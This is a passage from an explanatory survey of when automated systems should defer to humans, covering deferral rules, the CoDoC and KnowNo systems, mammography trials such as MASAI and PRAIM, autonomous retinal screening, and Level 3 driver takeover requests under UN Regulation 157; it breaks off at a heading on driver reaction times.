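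This calculation assumes that the clinician is equally accurate in every case, missing 15% of ill patients whether the machine estimated their probability of disease at 3% or 90%. She would probably do better on the obvious cases. But at an estimate of 40%, she would have to detect more than 98% of ill patients for a referral to be justified, so the result depends more on how heavily a miss is weighted than on this assumption. Near the edges of the band, a small change in her accuracy can reverse the decision.

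The rule also depends on the machine's probabilities being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In the earlier example, the rule clears the 700 patients in the lowest-risk group. If their true risk were 3% instead of 1%, the system should refer them all, even to the fallible clinician.

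### Learning where the human errs

Chow's rule charges a fixed price for asking. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that price with the human's own error on each case, and called the method learning to defer. They trained a model with two outputs, a prediction and a decision on whether to pass the case on. The human is outside the training, and the model has to adapt to whatever that person tends to do. The quantity to minimise is

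total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss]

where s is 1 if the system passes the case on and 0 if it answers. Only the answer that the system actually uses counts, so a bad prediction does no harm on a case that goes to the human. If the human's loss were the same on every case, the formula would reduce to the older method with its fixed price, as Madras and colleagues prove.

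Their example is a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the rare kind without pigment. A rule based on the program's confidence would refer those cases to a doctor, but the program should keep them if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best policy for the case where all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking the expert. The system should defer when the probability that its best answer is right is no higher than the probability that the expert is right, given what the system can see. Suppose a program is 90% sure of its answer about an ordinary mole, and the doctor is right about such moles 95% of the time. For an unpigmented mole, the program is 70% sure and the doctor is right 60% of the time. The program should refer the ordinary mole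 to the doctor and handle the unpigmented one itself, even though it is more confident about the ordinary one.

A computer can't easily train a system by counting its errors, because the count jumps when a decision changes and gives no hint of which small adjustment would help. Mozannar and Sontag's solution treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer". On each training case, the loss is

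−log(share given to the true answer) − log(share given to "defer"), with the second term only if the expert was right

Training always raises the share of the true answer, but it raises the share of "defer" only on cases the expert gets right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the shares settle in proportion to the probability of each answer and the probability that the expert is right. For the unpigmented mole, the two answers have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the expert has a 0.60 probability of being right, which gives shares of about 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38. The first answer has the largest share, so the network keeps the case. For the ordinary mole, "defer" has the largest share, at 0.49 against 0.46 for the more likely answer, so the network defers.

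Mozannar and Sontag show that training the best possible classifier first and then comparing its confidence with the expert's record works for an unrestricted model but can fail for a simple one. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only draw a straight line. Training the classifier alone produces a line that separates neither group well, while training it together with the deferral rule allows it to ignore the expert's group and fit the other.

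The early evidence came largely from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants and of patients, and trained a second program, with some extra information, to stand in for the human. In one test they reversed 30% of this simulated human's decisions for one subgroup, younger defendants or male patients. The deferring models learned to send the simulated human fewer cases from that subgroup and more of the others. On the defendants' data, the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated human alone, even though the simulated human was the less accurate of the two. The test shows that the method can find a consistent weakness, but not that doctors' weaknesses are as consistent as one set by an experimenter.

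### CoDoC and past clinical decisions

Hospitals often can't retrain the diagnostic software they buy, because regulation or the maker's licence forbids changes. CoDoC, from Google and its research partners, leaves the software unchanged and adds a small program that decides when to use the software's answer. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes CoDoC, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2023.

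For each past case, the added program learns from the software's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis as established by a biopsy or other test. It never uses the images. It estimates how the scores are distributed among ill and healthy patients whom the clinician diagnosed correctly or incorrectly, then calculates for every possible score whether the clinician or the software is more likely to serve the patient better. The user sets how much weight a gain in sensitivity gets relative to a loss of specificity. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that the system typically accepts the software's answer at very low and very high scores and defers to the clinician in the middle.

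CoDoC's deferral range resembles Chow's band, but its edges come from the clinicians' record instead of an assumed accuracy. These edges are hard to set when few patients are ill. One American dataset had only 26 cancers for tuning, and many pairs of thresholds would fit so few cases equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimated curves before finding where they cross. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets, but with the small one it improved results on new patients.

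The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. British screening uses two readers, with a third opinion if necessary. When CoDoC deferred cases to that process and let the software decide the rest, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, sensitivity was no worse, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues reported 25% fewer false positives, although the rounded specificities imply a cut of about a fifth. Dvijotham and Cemgil wrote that the system achieved this "without missing any true positives", but sensitivity was about 68% in both arrangements, so they can only mean that it missed no more cancers than the readers did. Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible at the time.

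The tuberculosis results were more mixed. In chest X-rays from Dhaka, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15% for three of five commercial programs but did not improve the two strongest. To test whether a better deferral rule could help those two, the researchers let the system learn from the test cases and defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, it barely improved on the software. A rule that uses only the software's score can't identify the cases clinicians get right if those cases are spread evenly across the scores.

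A score can still reflect patient characteristics that are not inputs to the deferral rule. In the English data, the software had much lower specificity than the readers for women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases even though age was not one of its inputs. It recovered much of the lost accuracy in that group but did not outperform the readers.

All of these are reconstructions from old records. They use a radiologist's opinions from a period when she read every scan to simulate a workflow where she would read perhaps a third. They also assume that she reads independently of the software. Only a prospective trial can test what she would do with the cases such a system sends her.

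### Conformal prediction and a robot that asks

A robot in an office kitchen is told to "place the bowl in the microwave". The counter has a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on it, and the metal one could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system built for situations like this. A large language model, a program trained to predict text, proposes up to four actions, and the system adds another option, "an option not listed here". The model scores each option.

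The scores alone aren't a safe basis for acting, because language models can be confident and wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any scoring program into one that produces a set of plausible answers:

1. People collect sample situations, 400 in these experiments, and mark the correct action in each.
2. For each situation, the computer subtracts the model's score for the correct action from 1. A high result means that the model gave the right action little credit.
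3. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 15%. The computer sorts the 400 results and takes the 341st smallest, because 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up. Suppose its value is 0.80.
4. In a new situation, the system keeps every action that scores at least 1 − 0.80, or 0.20.
5. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay in the set of options and the robot asks a human. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85, the robot acts without asking.

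The method works because a new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the sorted list. It therefore has about an 85% chance of falling within the first 341, and whenever it does, the correct action is in the set. This holds even if the model's scores are poor.

That 85% is an average over all the samples of 400 cases that the researchers might have drawn, so the threshold from any one sample may give a lower rate. They therefore set a stricter threshold, to be 99% sure that their sample would give a rate of at least 85%. With 400 cases and a 15% target, that means calibrating for a failure rate of about 11%. For tasks with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest score that the correct action received at any step, so one threshold covers the whole sequence.

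In 50 trials with a real arm that sorted toy food, KnowNo chose correct plans in 76%, against a target of 75%. Without help, the same language model managed 41%. To reach its success rate, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method that added up scores until they passed a threshold needed help at 72% of steps for the same success rate. When the researchers switched to a language model that was biased towards the last options on the list, KnowNo still met its target on the kitchen task, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

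The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not the physical work. In the kitchen trials, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has correctly identified the objects in front of it and that the person answers truthfully and correctly. New situations must come from the same source as the 400 samples, so the guarantee doesn't carry over from the kitchen where the robot was calibrated to one with different equipment.

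Where the guarantee holds, it is only an average over situations. A robot that succeeds 85% of the time could fail on every metal bowl, if metal bowls are rare. Conformal prediction also counts a fire and the wrong brand of soda as one failure each, whereas Chow's rule would give the fire a larger penalty. A hospital that used conformal prediction to choose between drugs would have to set separate failure rates for dangerous and harmless mix-ups, and collect enough samples of each.

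### Language models that judge when to ask

Ren and colleagues also tried asking the language model directly whether it was certain. This worked well at some success rates, but the user could not set the rate. Researchers have since studied whether a model can weigh the downsides itself.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave language models explicit costs for a wrong action and for passing the case on. The stated costs affected the decision only when the models used extended thinking, which means writing out their reasoning before answering. The researchers brought the decisions closer to the best policy by further training the models on worked examples of such reasoning. A hospital that writes "missing a disease is very costly" into a program's instructions therefore can't assume that more cases will reach a doctor. It would have to check by changing the stated cost and counting the referrals.

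Some designs put a second model between the first one and the person. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), a small model passes hard questions to a larger one, which can pass them to a human expert. This system did better than a single model on the medical exam questions in MedMCQA, but not on those in MedQA.

All the methods so far decide once per case. A program that is halfway through a long task may need to decide again at each step, as new evidence comes in. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem. At every step, the program estimates whether it will eventually succeed and weighs stopping now against continuing to watch. The helper in that study is a stronger model. A human helper would take longer to understand a half-finished task, so the program would have to stop earlier.

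### Unfamiliar inputs and changed data

Every method described here sets its thresholds using past cases. New cases may differ from those, for instance because the hospital has bought another scanner or begun to screen younger patients. Researchers call this distribution shift. The program may then assign high confidence to wrong answers, and a rule that refers only low-confidence cases to a human will miss these errors.

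*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested confidence-based deferral in models that interpret satellite images. On clean images, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence made the rest more accurate. As the researchers degraded the images with effects such as cloud and motion blur, this gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative. On average, the models made highly confident errors on about 10% of the test images. The same failure could occur in any medical model that stays confident when its input gets worse.

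A learned deferral rule can fail in stranger ways. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) added noise and blur to medical images. With one learned method, lowering the penalty for referral sometimes led to fewer referrals, when a user would expect more. Learned deferral also consistently referred images that the program had classified correctly. The deferral rule is itself a trained model, so it too can receive inputs unlike its training data.

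One defence is a separate test for unfamiliarity. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental study of rivers, measures how far each new case lies from the training data. If the distance is greater than for 95% of the training cases, the system raises its estimated risk of error to at least one half. With the costs in the disease example, a "healthy" answer would then have an expected cost of at least 50 and an "ill" answer at least 2.5. Both exceed 2, so every unfamiliar patient would go to the clinician, provided that she makes almost no errors. The test would also send her about 5% of ordinary patients unnecessarily.

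The study calls this "a conditional fail-safe, not a robustness guarantee". The test detects only inputs that look different. If a new treatment changes which patients become ill but their scans look the same, the measured distance stays small and the system keeps operating.

Retraining the deferral rule on local data can recover some of the accuracy lost at a new site. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied their British and American mammogram software to women at a new American centre, its accuracy fell. They retrained only the deferral rule, and the combined system then outperformed both the software alone and the local readers. They reported a gain after tuning on as few as 40 local cases. But someone has to notice the shift first, and it may take years to learn whether a cleared patient had cancer.

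### The person who receives the referral

The clinician's sensitivity of 0.85 in the disease example would normally come from a study of all kinds of patients. The system refers only some patients to her, and if their cases are harder than average, she will do worse on them. If her sensitivity on referred cases is only 0.70, the expected loss from a referral becomes 2.5 + 29.5p, and the referral band shrinks from 0.029–0.128 to about 0.035–0.072. A hospital that kept the original thresholds would refer many patients whom the machine should have flagged.

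She may also read a case differently because it was referred. She might look longer, knowing that the case was difficult for the machine, or become more willing to call a patient ill, since a larger share of the patients she now sees are ill. If she sees the machine's output, automation bias could also affect her reading. A deferral rule trained on her old decisions doesn't account for these changes. Some could help and others could do harm, so only her results on referred cases can show the overall effect.

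An expert's accuracy also changes from hour to hour. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, criticise most earlier work for treating the expert's reliability as fixed, although it varies with fatigue and cognitive biases. Their method gives the deferral rule a record of the expert's recent right and wrong answers, so that it can send fewer cases when the expert is doing badly. They tested it on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech. The record would be hard to keep up to date in a hospital, because the biopsy result that shows whether a tired radiologist was right may not arrive until the following week, whereas an expert who labels photographs can get feedback within seconds.

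### More referrals than staff

Chow's rule considers each case separately and doesn't limit the number of referrals. With a perfect clinician, it would refer 250 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier table: the 150 with a 10% probability of illness and the 100 with a 40% probability. If the department can read only 150 cases, the system has to rank them. One option in the river study is to rank cases by how much a referral would reduce the expected loss. At 10%, the machine's best answer has an expected loss of 4.5 and a referral has a loss of 2, a reduction of 2.5 per patient. At 40%, the reduction is only 1, because flagging the patient is already a fairly good answer. The clinician should therefore see the 150 patients at 10%, although they are less likely to be ill.

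A fixed quota suits a day's batch of scans. When cases arrive continuously, each referral also delays the ones behind it, so the penalty for a referral rises with the length of the queue. With the fallible clinician, raising this penalty from 2 to 3 narrows the referral band to about 0.041–0.077. Above roughly 3.6, the band disappears and the machine should decide every case. Under this rule, a patient with a probability of 10% would see a clinician on a quiet morning but not on a busy afternoon. The rule minimises the total penalty, but a hospital might reject it as unfair or hire another reader.

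*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that shares a queue with human experts, and accounts for both the experts' time and the time spent waiting. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), the system learns as it works who is good at which cases, and keeps each person's long-run share of the work within a limit. Most earlier methods, including those that allowed for workload, fixed the rule for deferring in advance from old data.

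*To Defer or Not to Defer?* models a system that learns while in use but receives the correct answer only for the cases it refers, and only after an expert has reviewed them. A longer queue therefore also slows learning. If the system wrongly clears a certain kind of patient, no expert sees those patients and nothing corrects the error. A department could have its experts review a random sample of the cleared cases, but this would take up some of their already limited time.

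## Deferral tested in medical screening

Researchers developed most deferral rules on old records or simulated experts. Breast screening has since provided much larger tests on real patients. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all are normal and radiologists are scarce. Software that could identify which scans need two readers, one or none would save much of this work. Screening for diabetic eye disease already uses software that gives a result without a specialist.

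### One reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four Swedish sites from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 of them to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial program. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so a person still read every scan. In 342 cases the software failed, and the women received standard care instead.

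Transpara also helped with the reading by letting radiologists see its score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, it marked suspicious areas, which radiologists displayed only after finishing their own reading. Under the protocol, they were to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group, but false positives were nearly equal, at 772 and 765. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

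In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues estimated that the system had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work. They assumed a rate of 50 examinations an hour and did not time the readings.

MASAI changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them raised detection. Removing a second reader would normally lower detection, which suggests that the scores and marks more than made up for the loss. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence readers and designed the trial to use that influence. A radiologist may be more willing to recall a woman whose scan is scored as high-risk, and may raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans. However, the readers did not simply follow the program, as they recalled only 39% of the women it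 placed in the top 1% for risk.

The results come from one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one program. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists in the safety analysis had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. A department with less experienced staff might do worse with a single reader.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

A higher detection rate doesn't prove that a screening method is safe. When radiologists clear a woman, she has no biopsy, so nobody learns of a missed cancer until she notices a lump or has another mammogram. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

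The interval cancer rate takes years to measure. MASAI enrolled its last participant in December 2022, and the researchers then needed two years of follow-up and about six months for the cancer registry to catch up. The results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (about 93 women).

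The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The protocol allowed up to 20% more interval cancers than in the control group. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to an 18% increase, so the AI-supported method passed by a small margin. The data do not establish a reduction, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 known cancers) and 73.8% in the control group (262 of 355), and specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the difference in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If these counts are taken at face value, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would probably have been found at that screening, when they might have been larger,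 and others might never have caused harm.

One harm of screening is overtreatment, the treatment of harmless cancers. Hernström and colleagues were somewhat reassured by the types of cancer found. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but no more of the low-grade ones that are least likely to progress. Later screening rounds should give more evidence, because early detection ought to leave fewer advanced cancers to find.

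Many interval cancers are not reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 cancers that appeared after three-dimensional mammography. Radiologists classified 17% as clearly missed and 41% as invisible on the earlier images. The rest showed only minimal signs.

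If the Swiss share applied to MASAI's control group, perfect reading would have caught about 29 of its 93 interval cancers. A realistic improvement would catch fewer, so it would be hard to detect even in a trial of 100,000 women. Randomisation still makes the comparison fair, because cancers that no reader could have seen should be equally common in both groups.

The hospital may be using different software by the time such results are available. Lång and colleagues plan to store the MASAI mammograms so researchers can run newer versions of the program on them. That would show how a new version scores the old scans, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores.

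### A warning after a dismissed scan

The German PRAIM study tested a program that labels only the clearest cases. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, with two radiologists reading every scan. The program, Vara MG, tagged about 57% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed nothing while a radiologist read the scan. If the radiologist judged the scan normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the warning.

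This order lets the radiologist form her own opinion before she sees the program's. In the AI group of 260,739 women, the program identified 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious. Radiologists had dismissed 2,233 of these, which triggered an alert. They changed their decision on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

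The normal tags were usually but not always right. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged normal and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls.

In PRAIM, the two radiologists reading each examination independently chose whether to use the viewer with AI, so women were not randomly assigned to groups. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, and in the control group if neither did. The worklist already showed the normal tags, and some radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first lacked a way to enlarge all four images together, and because colleagues could compare their annotations more easily if they had used the same software.

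The control group therefore had a larger share of suspicious scans, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each pair of readers was to use the AI viewer for tagged and untagged scans, then weighted each examination by the probability of the opposite choice. If a pair used the viewer for 90 of 100 tagged scans, each of those 90 would count as 0.1 of an examination and each of the other 10 as 0.9, so both groups would have a total weight of 9.

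| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher, with a confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. Weighting changed the recall comparison even more, from a clearly higher rate with AI to a slightly lower one. So the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the weighting.

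Weighting can correct only for what the researchers measured. If radiologists opened the AI viewer more often when they were rested, or used the other viewer when a scan looked difficult for reasons the tag did not capture, those choices would explain some of the difference. Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias is still possible. Some control readings were also exposed to AI, since a radiologist who had seen the worklist before switching software knew which scans lacked the normal tag. MASAI, which was randomised, also found more cancers, which makes the result more believable.

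PRAIM did not measure how much time the program saved, because the software recorded no reading times for the control group. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal and 30 seconds for scans with no tag or warning, but normal scans are easier and might have been quicker to read even without the tag.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. In the AI group, screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, but spared 1,885 women a false alarm. The calculation excludes cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed. These would become known only through interval cancers, which the researchers left for follow-up after two to three years.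 The makers updated the AI models three times during the study, so those cancers will not all relate to the same version.

### Deciding only when certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands proposed letting the program decide alone only when its uncertainty is low. RSNA, which publishes *Radiology*, summarised their paper in that journal in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The program estimates the probability of cancer and, separately, how uncertain that probability is. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the scan. Otherwise, the program decides by itself, recalling the woman if the probability is above a threshold and clearing her if it is not.

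The program estimates uncertainty by calculating an entropy for the most suspicious region of the scan. This entropy is highest when a score is midway between "cancer" and "no cancer". In one example, a 67-year-old woman had a cancer that both radiologists had seen. The program scored her scan at 40, below its recall threshold, so on that score alone she would not have been recalled. But its uncertainty was 0.86, high enough for the hybrid strategy to pass the scan to radiologists.

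The researchers used 41,469 examinations done in Utrecht from 2003 to 2018. They set the thresholds on half of the data and tested the strategy on the other half. The program's predictions were certain for 38% of examinations, so radiologists would have read only the other 62%. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9, and the cancer detection rate 6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7. One cancer found at screening would have been missed because the program's prediction was certain but wrong. It was an in situ cancer that the first of the two original readers had also judged normal.

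The 38% saving comes from a simulation, so no radiologist worked under this system and no woman received a result from it. The saving is also in examinations rather than time, and the uncertain scans that remain may take longer to read. Verboom has called for further research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure the effect on reading time.

Old records also can't fully test the program's own recalls. Women whom the radiologists cleared had no further tests at the time, so if the program would have recalled one of them, a cancer would be on record only if it surfaced later. The dataset had 34 interval cancers, about 17 of them in the half used for testing, which is too few to compare the strategies on this measure.

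The program would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom said that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and that it might be more acceptable for radiologists to check these recalls too. This would add only four or five cases per 1,000 examinations. Having radiologists check the far more numerous scans that the program clears with confidence would remove most of the saving.

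### The cases that reach the reader

Radiologists learn on an ordinary mix of scans, in which cancer is rare, and a system that sorts the scans changes that mix. In the MASAI safety analysis, Lång and colleagues published the number of cancers found at each risk level. The last column below scales these numbers to 5,000 examinations, roughly what many of the trial's radiologists read in a year.

| Examinations | Number | Cancers found | Cancers per 5,000 |
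|---|---|---|---|
| AI group, score 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 |
| AI group, score 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 24 |
| AI group, score 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 362 |
| Control group, unsorted | 40,024 | 203 | 25 |

A radiologist who read only the lowest-risk scans would find about one cancer a year and might come to expect every scan to be normal, while a radiologist who read only scans with a score of 10 would find about one cancer a day.

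MASAI only partly tested this change. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the control group, so the radiologists still spent about half their sessions on ordinary scans. If a hospital used the system for everyone, its radiologists would lose that practice.

Leaving out the examinations that PRAIM's program tagged as normal would similarly raise the share of women with a detected cancer, from about one in 160 to one in 70.

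Deferral by uncertainty selects for difficult examinations more than for cancer. In Verboom's data, cancer was about as common among the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as among the certain ones (9.8), but the uncertain group contained more young women with dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read. Verboom told AuntMinnieEurope (*Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*) that radiologists also made more mistakes on the scans the program was uncertain about.

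### Results without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, which is called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can prevent blindness, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR is a program that lets a family doctor's clinic test for the disease. Staff photograph each eye twice, and the program reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the images.

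Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic*, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in the United States. Clinic staff photographed participants' eyes after four hours of training. A specialist reading centre graded a separate set of wider and more detailed images, and its grades served as the correct answers. Among the 819 participants with complete results, the AI system, IDx-DR, flagged 173 of 198 with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and cleared 556 of 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. None of the 25 people it missed had the most advanced form of the disease. The FDA then authorised IDx-DR, its first authorisation of an autonomous AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine.

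IDx-DR checks the quality of the photographs before it gives a diagnosis. If they are poor, staff can retake them, and after three failed attempts the program recommends drops to widen the pupils. Nearly a quarter of participants needed the drops. Even so, 33 of the 852 people whom the reading centre graded got only the result "insufficient image quality", and 10 of them had more than mild disease.

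The trial's sensitivity and specificity exclude these 33 people. If a clinic refers all of them to a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with disease (88%) are referred, compared with only 173 (83%) if it treats a missing result as negative.

Photographs can fail much more often than they did in the trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the program on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. They used no pupil-dilating drops and allowed no new photographs after the program rejected a set. Staff could not obtain images from 10.5% of the patients, and the program could not analyse the images of another 26.1%, so more than a third received no grade. Among the patients it graded, IDx-DR agreed exactly with an ophthalmologist's examination in 54% of cases, rated the disease too severe in 41% and too mild in 5%. Overrating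 leads to an unnecessary referral only when a patient with mild or no disease receives a moderate or severe grade.

Patients whose images the program could not analyse had an average age of 61, compared with 46 for those it could grade. Cataracts and small pupils made failure more likely. Staff obtained no images from 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with about a tenth of patients overall. A service that didn't follow up its failed tests would miss some of the people who most needed treatment. Practice helped the staff. A medical student's share of unusable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

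*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer autonomous program, AEYE-DS, with expert graders in three prospective studies of more than 1,200 patients. Some of the authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

Oxipit's ChestLink, which obtained European certification in 2022, writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it is highly confident that the image shows nothing abnormal, and leaves all other X-rays to a radiologist. A normal report has to exclude many conditions, from a small tumour to a broken rib, and the signs of a missed one may appear within days or after years. Breast screening programmes can count interval cancers through a registry, but hospitals have no single list of everything that a chest X-ray might have missed.

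## Asking a driver to take back control

A driver who gets a takeover request from a Level 3 car has only seconds to respond, and she may have spent the last half hour watching a film.

### From the request to a standstill

UN Regulation No. 157, the rule for lane-keeping cars, sets out what a car must do before, during and after it asks the driver to take back control. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations records. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The 2023 text from UNECE allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself while stopping for an unresponsive driver.

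The driver has to switch the system on deliberately. It starts only if she is belted in and available, the sensors pass a self-check, the data recorder is working, and the road and weather are suitable.

While the system drives, it keeps checking that the driver could take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the system sends a takeover request. It counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must send a takeover request.

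These limits add up. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after giving the required signs. The car could take 30 seconds to detect this, warn her for another 15, and then wait ten seconds after the request before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost two kilometres with nobody available to take over. A system that detects closed eyes could react much sooner. The car is also still driving itself throughout, so the danger arises only if it meets something it can't handle.

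The car can also issue a request when it detects a condition beyond its limits, such as roadworks, missing lane markings, bad weather or a failed sensor. The table shows what happens when the driver doesn't respond, assuming the car holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at a constant 4 metres per second squared.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
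| 0 s | Shows a light, adds a sound or vibration, and turns off films and games on its built-in screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and starts the minimal risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Stands still | 524 m |

The car may slow down before the ten seconds are up, but it shouldn't stop unless something such as a traffic queue forces it to. It also has to control the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver can see when she takes over.

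The driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. During a takeover request, she only needs to take hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that she is attentive. If she brakes with her hands off the wheel, the car slows and issues a takeover request but continues to steer.

If the driver does nothing, the car heads for the safest stopping place it can reach. This may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes. Otherwise, it stops in its own lane. It then stays there until someone drives it, and the driver must restart the engine before she can switch the system back on.

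The regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. When a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without relying on the driver, and it may delay returning control until the danger has passed.

### How long drivers take

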